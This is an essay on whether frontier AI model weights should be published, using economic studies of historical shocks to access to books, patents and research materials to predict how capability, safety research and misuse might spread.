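# What Historical Shocks to Knowledge Access Predict About Releasing Frontier Model Weights

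## Open weights, access shocks and how causal studies measure them

The developer of an open-weight AI model has published the model's trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let outsiders use the model only through an app or a programming interface. The strongest models are closed. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Much of the disagreement is about how widely the capability would spread, whether safety research would speed up, and how much misuse would follow.

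Economists have measured similar effects outside AI, when access to books, journals, patents, laboratory materials and technical know-how suddenly opened or closed. They compared the people affected with similar people who were not. Their results are a starting point for predicting the effects of publishing weights. How useful they are depends on how such studies work and on how closely a model, which can perform tasks as well as convey information, resembles a book.

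### The dispute of 2026

The question reached the US government in July 2026. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would release the weights by July 27. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, reported that within days the Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser had floated sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. American developers had accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

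Technology companies answered with an open letter dated July 24, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed it, and Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining. The signatories write that the pioneers of open-source software in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and that open-source code now supports most of the internet. They expect open weights to bring similar benefits, including cheaper access for start-ups and universities, more competition, and more people able to find and fix faults. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models.

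The software analogy is weaker than it looks. The history of software shows that openness and great progress can go together, but not how much of the progress openness caused, because we can't observe the same decades with closed code. Programmers also chose whether to open their code, so the open projects may have differed from the rest from the start.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. Amodei's main national security worry is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States has and uses it for military superiority or repression. Amodei considers it irrelevant to this danger whether that government publishes the weights. The lesser worry is that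 people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves have serious alignment problems. Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models for these threats, because developers can hardly monitor their use or apply guardrails. But Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not address the risk, since the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

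Amodei and the signatories disagree mostly about empirical questions. The signatories hold that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access favors defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense takes years. Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions. Those tests measure what a model can do, but not how many people will use it that way or what researchers elsewhere will build from the same weights. The historical studies observe this kind of behavior after the event. Both camps also have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products that gain from free models, while critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic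 CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The US government has not settled its policy on open-weight models. In August, the administration planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). By mid-October, it had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

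### What a developer releases and what a user needs

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and they contain much of what it has learned. People use a closed model through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests, look for abuse and cut off customers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model where nobody else sees the requests. A company can publish weights but keep its training data and methods private, so open weights are not the same as open source, which also requires enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer built the system.

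Downloading a model's weights is seldom enough to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning that a component is available, from access, meaning that people can use it in practice. The paper calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips to run at reduced numerical precision, and twelve to run at its original precision on the longest texts it accepts. Eight chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. Kimi K3 has roughly seven times as many parameters, and its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 such chips at the reduced precision. Hardware, money and engineering skill are complements, meaning things a person needs besides the released knowledge to use it. People who lack them can rent machines or pay a hosting company to run the open model for them. A hosting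 company can monitor what its customers do, which nobody can do with a private copy.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to specialize it or change its behavior. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital can fine-tune a model to handle the hospital's records, and a person can use the same technique to remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

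Nor can a developer take a release back. The contrast with hosted access became vivid in June 2026, when a US export-control order restricted two of Anthropic's models by users' nationality. The company could not practically enforce that rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web recounted. Weights offer no such switch. Copies stay on other people's disks, and license terms restrain only those who choose to obey them. (Developers can also pick arrangements between hosting and full publication.)

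A mistaken release is worse because it is irreversible, but estimating how much harm it adds takes a separate analysis. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with substitutes such as closed models or a web search. An analyst first identifies the threat and who poses it, then estimates the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then estimates what the release adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

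The Stanford account illustrates the point with a 2023 MIT study of what information open models could give someone who wanted to make a pandemic pathogen. The MIT researchers found the answers alarming and recommended against the spread of weights, but they did not check what the same person could find online. When RAND and OpenAI ran that comparison, participants with language models did not do significantly better than participants with only the internet. Those comparisons tested early models, and the Stanford researchers warned that low marginal risk at one time does not prove that the risk will be low later.

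The substitutes available in December 2026 are much stronger, though closed models lead. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, is the top open-weight model, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, is the top American one. On the firm's scale for comparing models over time, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323, which puts the best open model about three months behind the closed models on public sale.

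### Access shocks and the outcomes to predict

An access shock is a sudden change in who can obtain a body of knowledge, or at what cost, that the people affected did not choose. In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights as enemy property and began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, used that episode to study how access costs affect later research. In a summary for the Cato Institute they call the change "plausibly exogenous", meaning that it was caused by something outside what they wanted to measure, in this case the war rather than the scientific promise of any particular book.

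Developers choose which models' weights to release and when, so whatever follows a release may partly reflect the conditions that led to it. For example, a shortage of chips makes it more attractive to let other companies host a model, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. This possible confounding is a reason to look at shocks that nobody in the affected field arranged.

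Three outcomes matter for the prediction. The spread of capability is how many people and organizations can do something they could not do before, and how soon. The productivity of safety research is how much a given effort contributes to understanding and preventing model failures. Misuse is the harm that people do with the released model, and the part relevant to a release decision is the marginal risk. The historical evidence covers these outcomes unevenly. Scholars cite what they use, so economists can measure follow-on research, the new work that builds on an earlier result, by counting citations, papers or patents, but people who misuse knowledge rarely document their sources.

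### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that a government opens the copyrights on one group of science books and leaves a similar group alone. (The numbers here are invented.) Before the change, 40 new papers a year cite the opened books; afterwards, 70 do. The rise of 30 overstates what the government achieved if science was growing anyway. Citations to the comparison books, whose copyrights stayed in force, rose from 30 to 45 over the same years. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

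effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T is the outcome for the treated group (the one affected by the shock), and C is the outcome for the comparison group. The number 1 marks the period before the shock and 2 the period after. In the example, the effect is (70 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 15 papers a year.

The subtraction assumes that, without the shock, the opened books would also have gained 15 papers and reached 55. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe the 55, because the shock did happen. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. The comparison books' gain of 15 papers was a 50% increase. If the opened books would also have grown by 50%, they would have reached 60, and the estimated effect would shrink to 10. A researcher who works in raw counts makes the first assumption, and one who works in percentages makes the second.

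Another assumption is that nobody reacts before the shock arrives. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, advise researchers to adjust the date of the change when people had advance notice. Weight releases usually come with notice. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) published test scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, a week before anyone could download it.

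These studies estimate an average effect on the group that received the change. The 15 papers cover the books the government opened and provide little evidence about books it might have opened instead. This will matter for weights because developers have so far kept back many of their strongest models, and the effects of the models they published may not carry over to those.

### Checking earlier trends, and a third difference

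Researchers usually test the parallel-trends assumption on the years before the shock. If the opened books and the comparison books moved together for a decade beforehand, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the shock. This check can reveal real problems. For example, *Back to Feedback* (2025) describes a study of democracy and growth in which countries' GDP had, on average, dipped just before they became democracies, so a later recovery could be mistaken for an effect of democracy.

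A study can pass the check even when the two groups were already on different trends. In the book example, suppose that citations to the opened books had been growing by two papers a year more than citations to the comparison books, and that five years separate the two measurements. Ten of the 15 papers then come from the old trend. If yearly counts are noisy, the check can easily miss a gap of two papers. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) summarizes simulations that the economist Jonathan Roth matched to papers in three leading economics journals. In those simulations, trend differences that the usual test would catch only half the time often produced errors at least as large as the estimated effect. The problem gets worse if researchers go ahead only when the check finds nothing, because the remaining studies include those where chance hid a real difference.

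A triple difference adds one more comparison. Swiss-owned copyrights stayed out of the wartime program because Switzerland was neutral, so Biasi and Moser could compare German books with Swiss ones. They could also compare English-language authors, the most likely readers of American reprints, with authors who wrote in other languages. The American Economic Association describes how they combined the two comparisons. In the invented example, suppose the 15 papers are the estimate for English-language authors. Suppose also that among other-language authors, few of whom saw the reprints, the opened books still gained five more papers than the comparison books. Something other than the reprints was making the opened books more popular, and subtracting those five papers leaves 15 − 5 = 10.

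The triple-difference design needs a weaker assumption. Citations to the opened and comparison books may drift apart for unrelated reasons, as long as they do so equally among English-language and other-language authors. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) reports that more than one in 20 papers in top economics journals used the design in 2025. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another works in the plain two-period case but can mislead badly when the researcher also has to adjust for other characteristics, such as a book's field or age. If other-language authors also gained access to the reprints, the estimate of 10 is the difference between two effects and is smaller than the full effect on English-language authors.

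### Why the estimate is relative

The same difficulty affects every study of this family. Difference-in-differences measures how much better the treated group did than the comparison group, and this equals the total gain only if the shock left the comparison group alone. The invented data, 40 to 70 for the opened books and 30 to 45 for the others, fit several accounts of what happened:

| What the shock did to the comparison books | Their citing papers without the shock | Gain for opened books | Total gain | Estimate |
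|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Drew five papers away from them | 50 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Added five papers, as new ideas spread | 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 |

In the middle case, scientists mostly switched from one set of books to another, and the estimate is three times the true addition to science. In the last case, the estimate leaves out two-fifths of the benefit. The data cannot distinguish the three cases, so to estimate the total effect, a researcher needs outside evidence on who switched and who learned from whom.

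The effect of releasing model weights is harder to measure, since a release reaches the whole world on the same day. One could compare laboratories that have the chips to run Kimi K3 with laboratories that do not, but the second group can rent the model from a hosting company and read the first group's papers, so the release affects both groups. For safety research, a large relative gain might mean that researchers dropped other topics to work on the open model. For misuse, the total number of attacks matters. If criminals move from a closed model to an open one and commit the same crimes, attacks with open models increase but the marginal risk is zero.

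## How opening and closing access to scientific texts changed research

By mid-1941 American libraries could hardly buy German science books. The State Department had prohibited money transfers to Germany, and the German government had forbidden its publishers to ship new orders. The loss was serious, because German scientists led much of chemistry and mathematics and most American scientists could read their work in German. Biasi and Moser quote a letter to the secretary of state in which Ralph Munn, the president of the American Library Association, warned that scholarship "can not afford to be deprived of the German contribution". The American government responded with a reprint program that gave far more American readers access to German books than before. The First World War, a generation earlier, had instead reduced scientists' access to research on both sides.

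### The Book Republication Program

Between 1942 and 1944 the Alien Property Custodian, the official who managed seized enemy property, took over the copyrights on more than 100,000 German books. American publishers could bid for a license to reprint a title exactly. Each license lasted six months, with no extension. The Custodian could then license the same book to a competitor, so no publisher could count on a monopoly. The program therefore made German books cheaper but not free. Publishers still paid a small royalty to the US government, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *A Wartime Natural Experiment About Copyright* (2025).

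Biasi and Moser studied the 334 chemistry and mathematics books on the Custodian's 1944 list, 274 of them in chemistry. They left out 187 physics books because many leading physicists were working on secret projects and could not discuss their research. The average book was five years old in 1944, so the program made recent work easier to get. Prices fell by 25% on average. A quarter of the books became at least 40% cheaper, while 20 kept their old price and nine became more expensive. A set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, a standard tool in chemical laboratories, fell from $2,000 to $400.

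To find out whether researchers built on the books, Biasi and Moser counted citations between 1920 and 1970 to the 283 books that American libraries held and that had been cited at least once. English-language publications cited the average book 0.26 times a year before 1942 and 0.57 times a year afterwards. Citations from publications in other languages rose from 0.30 to 0.39 a year. The two series had moved almost identically until 1942. After adjusting for differences between books and between years, Biasi and Moser estimated that English-language citations rose by 0.21 more per book per year than the others, which is 80% of the earlier English-language level.

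Some flaws in this comparison make the estimate too low. Many American scientists kept publishing in German until the late 1960s, which puts their citations in the comparison group. When English translations appeared in the 1960s, scientists cited those instead of the German originals, and Biasi and Moser counted only the originals. A more worrying flaw would make the estimate too high. American science grew after the war, so English-language authors may have cited more of everything, reprinted or not.

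The Swiss books help with this problem because the program did not cover them, and Swiss chemists and mathematicians also wrote mostly in German. Biasi and Moser matched 214 German books with 39 Swiss ones by research field and by how often non-English authors had cited them before 1942. English-language citations to the German books rose by 0.39 a year more than citations to the Swiss books, an increase of 136%. Adjusting for the books' age as well halved the estimate to 0.19, which was only weakly significant.

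The Swiss books are a weak comparison group. Of the 334 German books, 87% were cited at least once, compared with 23% of the 2,130 Swiss books that Biasi and Moser started from. The most-cited Swiss book in the final sample received 41 English-language citations after 1942, while the most-cited German books received 235 each. American publishers chose which German books to reprint, and they had good reason to choose ones that would sell. Biasi and Moser concede that this would make their estimates too high for a book picked at random. Matching reduces the problem but can't remove it, because editors may have known things about a book's prospects that its earlier citations didn't show.

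The preferred estimate is a triple difference, which combines both comparisons. In the matched sample, English-language citations to the German books rose by 0.435 a year more than other-language citations to the Swiss books. Of that rise, 0.118 also appeared in other-language citations to the German books, for reasons unrelated to American reprints. Another 0.115 also appeared in English-language citations to the Swiss books, and probably reflects the general growth of English-language science. Subtracting both leaves 0.202 citations per book per year, or 67% of the prewar average of 0.300. The standard error of 0.088 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 125%, so the evidence that citations rose is good, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

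Biasi and Moser revised the study several times before it appeared in a journal. The 25% price cut, the 0.202 extra citations and the 67% increase also appear in *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article. The summary also reports that the number of new PhDs grew more near the reprinted books. The finer breakdowns by price, field and place come from the December 2018 draft.

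### Prices, libraries and laboratories

Biasi and Moser found that citations rose more for books whose prices fell more. Each 10% cut in a book's price was associated with 0.119 more English-language citations a year relative to other-language citations, which is 45% of the earlier average. Measured against the Swiss books, the increase in citations was 39%. Estimates range from 38% to 46% across versions and methods, and Economist Writing Every Day gives 40% for the published article, so "about 40%" is a fair summary.

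The same regression predicts no gain for a book whose price stayed the same; the estimate is slightly negative and not significant. The reprints lowered prices, but during the war they also replaced a supply that had stopped. If the restored supply had been the main cause of the gains, books reprinted at their old price should have gained readers too. Publishers set the prices themselves, though, and may have discounted the books they expected to sell widely. Biasi and Moser found little relation between a book's discount and its earlier citations from other-language authors, which makes this less likely.

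Cheaper books reached libraries that had not been able to afford them. By 1956 the university libraries of Ohio State, Oregon and Virginia held many of the reprints, while the Swiss books remained mostly in two wealthy collections, at Yale and at the John Crerar Library in Chicago. Before 1942, 64% of the mappable citations to the mathematics books came from the Northeast and Chicago. Afterwards they spread to the West and South. Places within 25 miles of a reprinted book gained 0.184 citations a year relative to places further away, from a base of 0.031. This comparison is weaker than the earlier ones because only 14 of the 101 places were further than 25 miles away, and libraries chose which books to buy. In an earlier draft, Biasi and Moser say that the geographic tests can't establish cause.

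Library purchases probably don't explain the whole effect. By 1956 the quarter of books with the largest discounts had reached 20 libraries, compared with 14 for the quarter with the smallest. This difference of about 40% is much smaller than the citation estimates would predict from the difference in price. Individuals and companies also bought copies. Biasi and Moser counted 158 libraries that owned the Beilstein handbook, but J.W. Edwards, which reprinted it, sold more than 600 sets. Some of the price effect may also be due to selection.

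The program increased citations to mathematics books far more than to chemistry books. English-language citations to the average mathematics book rose from 0.20 a year before 1942 to 1.89 in 1956, while those to the average chemistry book rose from 0.24 to 0.47. The average discount was similar in the two fields, but a 10% price cut led to about 0.06 more citations a year for a chemistry book and 0.30 for a mathematics book.

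Biasi and Moser explain the gap with a small model. A scientist pays a fixed price for access to existing knowledge, rents equipment, and does the research only if the result is worth more than both together. In its simplest form,

new knowledge = (existing knowledge)^(1−α) × (equipment)^α

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the field depends on equipment. A scientist who rents the best amount of equipment spends a share α of the result's value on it, and the remaining share, 1 − α, is the most that the scientist will pay for the book. Suppose (with invented numbers) that existing knowledge has a value of 100 and a unit of equipment costs 1. With α = 0.1, as might suit mathematics, the scientist will pay up to about 70 for the book. With α = 0.5 the limit is 25. Cutting the book's price from 80 to 60 brings in the mathematician and leaves the chemist where they were, because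 the laboratory is still too expensive.

The model is simple and assumes that a chemistry book and a mathematics book contain equally useful knowledge, but its prediction fits the data. Its logic extends to any released knowledge, including model weights, that people can use only with an expensive complement. For the German books, skilled people were another complement. A few of the reprinted mathematics books were by émigrés to the United States, such as Richard Courant and John von Neumann. Citations to these books rose more than citations to the other reprints or to émigrés' books that had not been reprinted. The émigrés account for too few citations to explain the overall result.

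### PhDs, patents and the delay

Citations measure what scientists acknowledge, which can differ from what they learn, so Biasi and Moser also looked at mathematics PhDs. After 1941, universities within 25 miles of a reprinted mathematics book awarded 0.80 more of them a year, relative to universities further away. The effect is large compared with the average of 0.36 before the program, but it is significant only at the 10% level. Universities that bought the books may also have been hiring better professors, who would have attracted more students anyway.

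Biasi and Moser report that patents citing the reprinted books rose by 15%, and NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018) repeats the number, but it does not match Biasi and Moser's own counts. They found 34 US patents that cited at least one of the books between 1920 and 1941, and 200 between 1942 and 1970. Patent citations per book rose almost fivefold, from 0.005 a year to 0.024. These raw counts are not adjusted for the general growth of patenting, so neither the 15% nor the fivefold figure is a good estimate of the program's effect. Of the 200 later patents, 190 cited a chemistry book. Chemists with company laboratories evidently used the cheaper books, and a count of scientific citations misses much of that use.

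These effects took years to appear. Biasi and Moser used the lending cards in 127 reprinted books at Stanford's library to find when each book was first borrowed. Two had been borrowed by 1941. Three more were first borrowed in 1944 and two in 1945, and first loans peaked at five in 1955. These numbers are small and come from one library, and libraries replaced the cards of popular books when they filled up, which hides early use. But citations also changed slowly. The gap between citations by English-language authors and by other authors first became significant in 1947, about five years after the program began, and was still growing at the end of the 1960s.

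The measured benefit therefore depends on the year the data end. Biasi and Moser's first comparison gives 0.119 extra citations a year, a 45% increase, with data to 1950. The increase is 57% with data to 1960 and 80% with data to 1970. The war slowed the early response, and scientists today find new work much faster than they did in the 1940s. But learning from a text and turning it into new research still takes years, and an open-weight model may not stay competitive that long.

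### The collapse of scientific exchange after 1914

From the summer of 1914, the First World War reduced access to scientific work by dividing scientists into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the armistice, Allied scientists extended the break by excluding German and Austrian colleagues from international associations and most conferences, a boycott that lasted until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how the break affected research.

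Harvard librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, which makes it possible to measure how much the First World War delayed access to foreign research. Before the war, the German chemistry journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took 100. The delay for *Nature*, published in Allied Britain, rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists also met less often, holding 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

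Iaria and colleagues took about 35,000 papers in 160 leading journals and sorted each paper's references to recent work into research from the author's own country, from other countries in the same wartime camp, and from outside the camp. After 1914, the share from outside the camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share from home, or 85% of its prewar level. This relative figure exaggerates the fall in the outside share itself. If an American author replaces a German reference with an American one, the foreign share falls and the home share rises by the same amount, so the difference between them changes by twice that amount. For references to the most important work, the same calculation gives a fall of 131%, although a share on its own cannot fall by more than 100%.

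After 1914, scientists probably cited less new research from enemy countries because they didn't know about it, rather than out of hostility. Iaria and colleagues checked citations to foreign papers published before the war, which everyone had already had the chance to read. Those citations did not dip after 1914, though scientists with a political grudge would presumably have dropped them too. Papers from neutral countries, whose scientists had no enemy to boycott, also kept citing foreign work as before.

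Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing 8,734 university scientists according to how much their field in their country had depended on foreign research before the war. Germany led biochemistry, for example, and 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from outside what became the Allied camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists each published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists', a loss of 33%. For Italian physicists, who relied on foreign frontier research more than almost anyone, the estimated loss is 55% relative to a field that relied only on research from home.

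War disrupts science in many ways besides cutting off knowledge, so the study had to separate those effects. The result stayed much the same when Iaria and colleagues compared only scientists of the same camp and field in the same year, when they left out chemists, many of whom were working on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at higher rates. Before the war, scientists in the dependent fields had been gaining on the others, so their later fall did not continue an earlier trend. The study can't separate the effect of missing journals from that of missing visits, letters and conferences, which spread much tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn from one another and don't write down. The 33% fall is therefore the combined effect of losing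 texts and contact with colleagues.

The quality of the research scientists lost access to mattered as much as the quantity. Iaria and colleagues defined frontier research as the papers that ended up among the most cited in their field, counting citations up to the present. Output fell about twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% as for those who had relied on the top 3%, and the drop was smaller again for the top 5%. Work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination suffered the most. Before the war, a scientist in a field like American biochemistry had about a one in a thousand chance of publishing such a paper in a given year, and the estimated fall after 1914 was just as large. Nobody at the time could have identified the top 1%, because it depends on later citations. Still, the finding suggests that access to good research is a poor replacement for access to the best. This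 is relevant to how much open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones, can help researchers.

The drop in papers published was 5 to 15 times as large for scientists with above-median output as for those below the median. Iaria and colleagues take this as a sign that frontier knowledge and a scientist's own ability are complements. But the comparison is in absolute numbers, and a scientist who publishes ten times as much will lose ten times as many papers from the same percentage drop. The result supports the claim that most of the lost science would have come from the most productive scientists, but it is weaker evidence that each of them was more sensitive to losing access.

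Scientists at poorer institutions gained the most from the Book Republication Program because it cut the price of German books that their libraries had been unable to buy. Scientists at rich universities already had the books in 1941, so the price cut did little for them. In 1914, by contrast, the war cut off everyone, including people at Harvard, and those who had been making the most use of frontier research had the most to lose. So the effects of a change in access depend largely on who had access before.

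The damage also outlasted the closure. By 1927 the German chemistry journal was arriving almost as promptly as before the war, but the output of scientists who had relied on the other camp's frontier research had not caught up by 1930.

### Patent libraries

To get the right to exclude competitors, inventors must explain how their invention works in a patent that anyone may read. But before the internet, an American who wanted to search the full collection of patents had to go to the Patent Office in Washington or to one of a few libraries that received copies. In 1975 there were 20 such libraries, mostly in the East and the industrial Midwest. The Patent Office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997.

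Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, used the expansion of the patent library network to measure how easier access to patents affected local inventors. To join, an existing library applied, set aside space for 20 years of patents and trained staff to help the public search them. The researchers compared the area around each new patent library with areas around similar libraries in the same state that belonged to a network holding other government documents, such as laws, but not patents. This comparison is sensible because nearly all patent libraries had belonged to that network first.

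Furman and colleagues found that after a patent library opened, patents from inventors within 15 miles rose by 8% to 20% relative to comparison areas. The preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, roughly the distance people will commute. They found no fall in patent quality. Most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the region but already familiar elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if inventors were picking up ideas from far away.

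Libraries applied to join, so a librarian might have applied because they expected a local boom. Furman and colleagues can't completely rule this out. But patenting per person had been similar in the two kinds of area before the openings, so the librarian would have had to predict the right year and the right technologies. Like every difference-in-differences result, the estimate is also relative, so it could partly reflect activity moving from neighboring areas to those with the libraries, though the researchers saw no sign that this explained the result.

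The effect was strongest in chemistry, where the cheaper German books had done less for scientific citations. This is partly because chemical patents usually give specific, usable information. Surveys find that chemical inventors do read patents, while critics have long complained that patents in other fields are written to reveal as little as possible. The readers probably matter too, since an inventor who goes to a library to study chemical patents is likely to have a laboratory already. Easier access can do a lot in a field that depends on equipment if readers have that equipment or the text is detailed enough to act on.

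### Why some openings did little

The patent libraries lost their effect once people could search patents on the internet, as Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) reported in the working-paper version of their study. A visit no longer gave people anything they couldn't get at home. Opening access helps to the extent that it removes a barrier that is still holding people back, so an estimate from a time with few substitutes will be too high for a time with many. The German books had been hard to replace. Biasi and Moser looked up the books that customers bought together with the four most-cited mathematics reprints, and nearly all of those other books had first appeared after 1942.

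The evidence on free journal articles is the most confusing. Many studies have found that free articles collect more citations. But authors may be more likely to pay for open access to their best papers, or to post them online, and Biasi and Moser note that even basic controls for quality shrank the citation advantage in work by the economists Mark McCabe and Christopher Snyder. In 2008, Philip Davis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random which articles to make free in 11 journals of the American Physiological Society. Readers downloaded the free articles more often, but scientists did not cite them more within 12 months.

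Biasi and Moser object that 12 months may be too short, and their own results give some support to this. A researcher who had checked the German reprints a year after the program started would also have found no effect. But the short period may not be the full explanation. People who write physiology papers mostly work at universities, many of which would already have subscribed to the journals. The extra downloads could have come from students, doctors and other readers who don't publish. If so, the trial found no effect on citations because the people who write papers had little to gain from free access, and a longer trial would have found little more. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations.

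The open-access mandate of the US National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of American medical research, fits the second explanation better. Scientists who take the agency's grants must make the resulting papers free, so they can't open only their best work. According to both Biasi and Moser and Iaria and colleagues, Kevin Bryan and Yasin Ozcan studied inventors instead of academics and found that the mandate increased inventors' citations to biomedical research. Inventors often work in companies, and a small company is less likely than a university to pay for hundreds of journals. If that explains the increase, free access reached people who put the research to use, but a study that counted only citations in scientific papers would have missed them.

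## How access to research materials and tools changed follow-on work

A paper can describe a gene, but a biologist who wants to experiment on that gene needs the DNA. In 2004 Melina Fan, who was finishing a PhD in Boston, asked 20 laboratories for plasmids, pieces of DNA that each carry a gene. Only about half replied, according to Scudellari's *Sharing Made Easy*.

Model weights are more like research materials than like a book. A book helps only someone who learns what is in it and then does the work. A cell line, an engineered mouse or a gene database does part of the work itself, and a scientist can use it without knowing how it was made. Users can often alter it too, as when a laboratory crosses two strains of mice or fine-tunes a model. It is also expensive to recreate. Furman and Stern (2007) warned that researchers without access to earlier work have to redo it. For a strain of mice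 that means months of engineering and breeding, and for a frontier model it means repeating the training.

Living research materials are only partly like model weights. They can multiply, as *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* points out, so one sample can supply many laboratories. But someone has to feed the mice and freeze the cells, and the copies are not always reliable. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, HeLa cells, which all descend from one patient's cancer, contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines and misled cancer researchers. Model weights can be copied exactly at almost no cost. So can a gene database, but it supplies only information.

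### Biological resource centers

A biological resource center stores cell lines, microorganisms and DNA, checks their identity, and sends samples to laboratories that ask for them. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia. The most important discoveries tend to end up in these centers, so comparing papers whose materials they hold with all other papers would exaggerate the benefit of access. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) avoids this bias by studying materials that moved suddenly into the ATCC from less accessible collections. It assumes that the moves were unrelated to how promising each material was. It compares 108 papers that relied on these materials with 108 similar papers whose materials stayed as accessible as before.

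Citations to papers rose by 57% to 135% after the research materials linked to them moved to biological resource centers, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. The gain was 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for papers in lesser-known ones. Furman and Stern estimate, in a calculation they call rough, that the centers cut the cost of each citation to about a tenth.

The sample is small, and the range of estimates is wide. The transfer also changed two things at once, making the materials easier to get and placing them with an institution that vouches for their identity. That assurance mattered to biologists who remembered HeLa contamination, and MIT News suggests the added confidence may explain the larger gain for lesser-known journals. Downloading a model's weights brings no such independent check, but it lets two laboratories test exactly the same model, whereas the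 developer of a hosted model can change it at any time.

### The mouse agreements

Engineered mice offer a cleaner case, because contracts both created the barrier and removed it. DuPont, the American chemical company, controlled patents on Cre-lox mice, which let researchers switch a gene on only in chosen types of cell, and Onco mice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. It imposed strict terms on academics, including reach-through rights, which gave it a claim on the results of later research that used the mice. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH) signed two agreements with DuPont that gave academics a free license without reach-through rights and ensured that the Jackson Laboratory, the largest nonprofit supplier of research mice, would distribute the animals.

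In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used the agreements as a shock to access, since mouse geneticists had not expected the timing or scope of the change. A journal article describes the first development of each engineered mouse, so citations to that article trace the mouse's later use. Of the more than 2,000 such articles they collected, about 10% described Cre-lox or Onco mice. The rest described mice that the agreements did not cover, including knock-out mice, in which researchers have turned off a gene.

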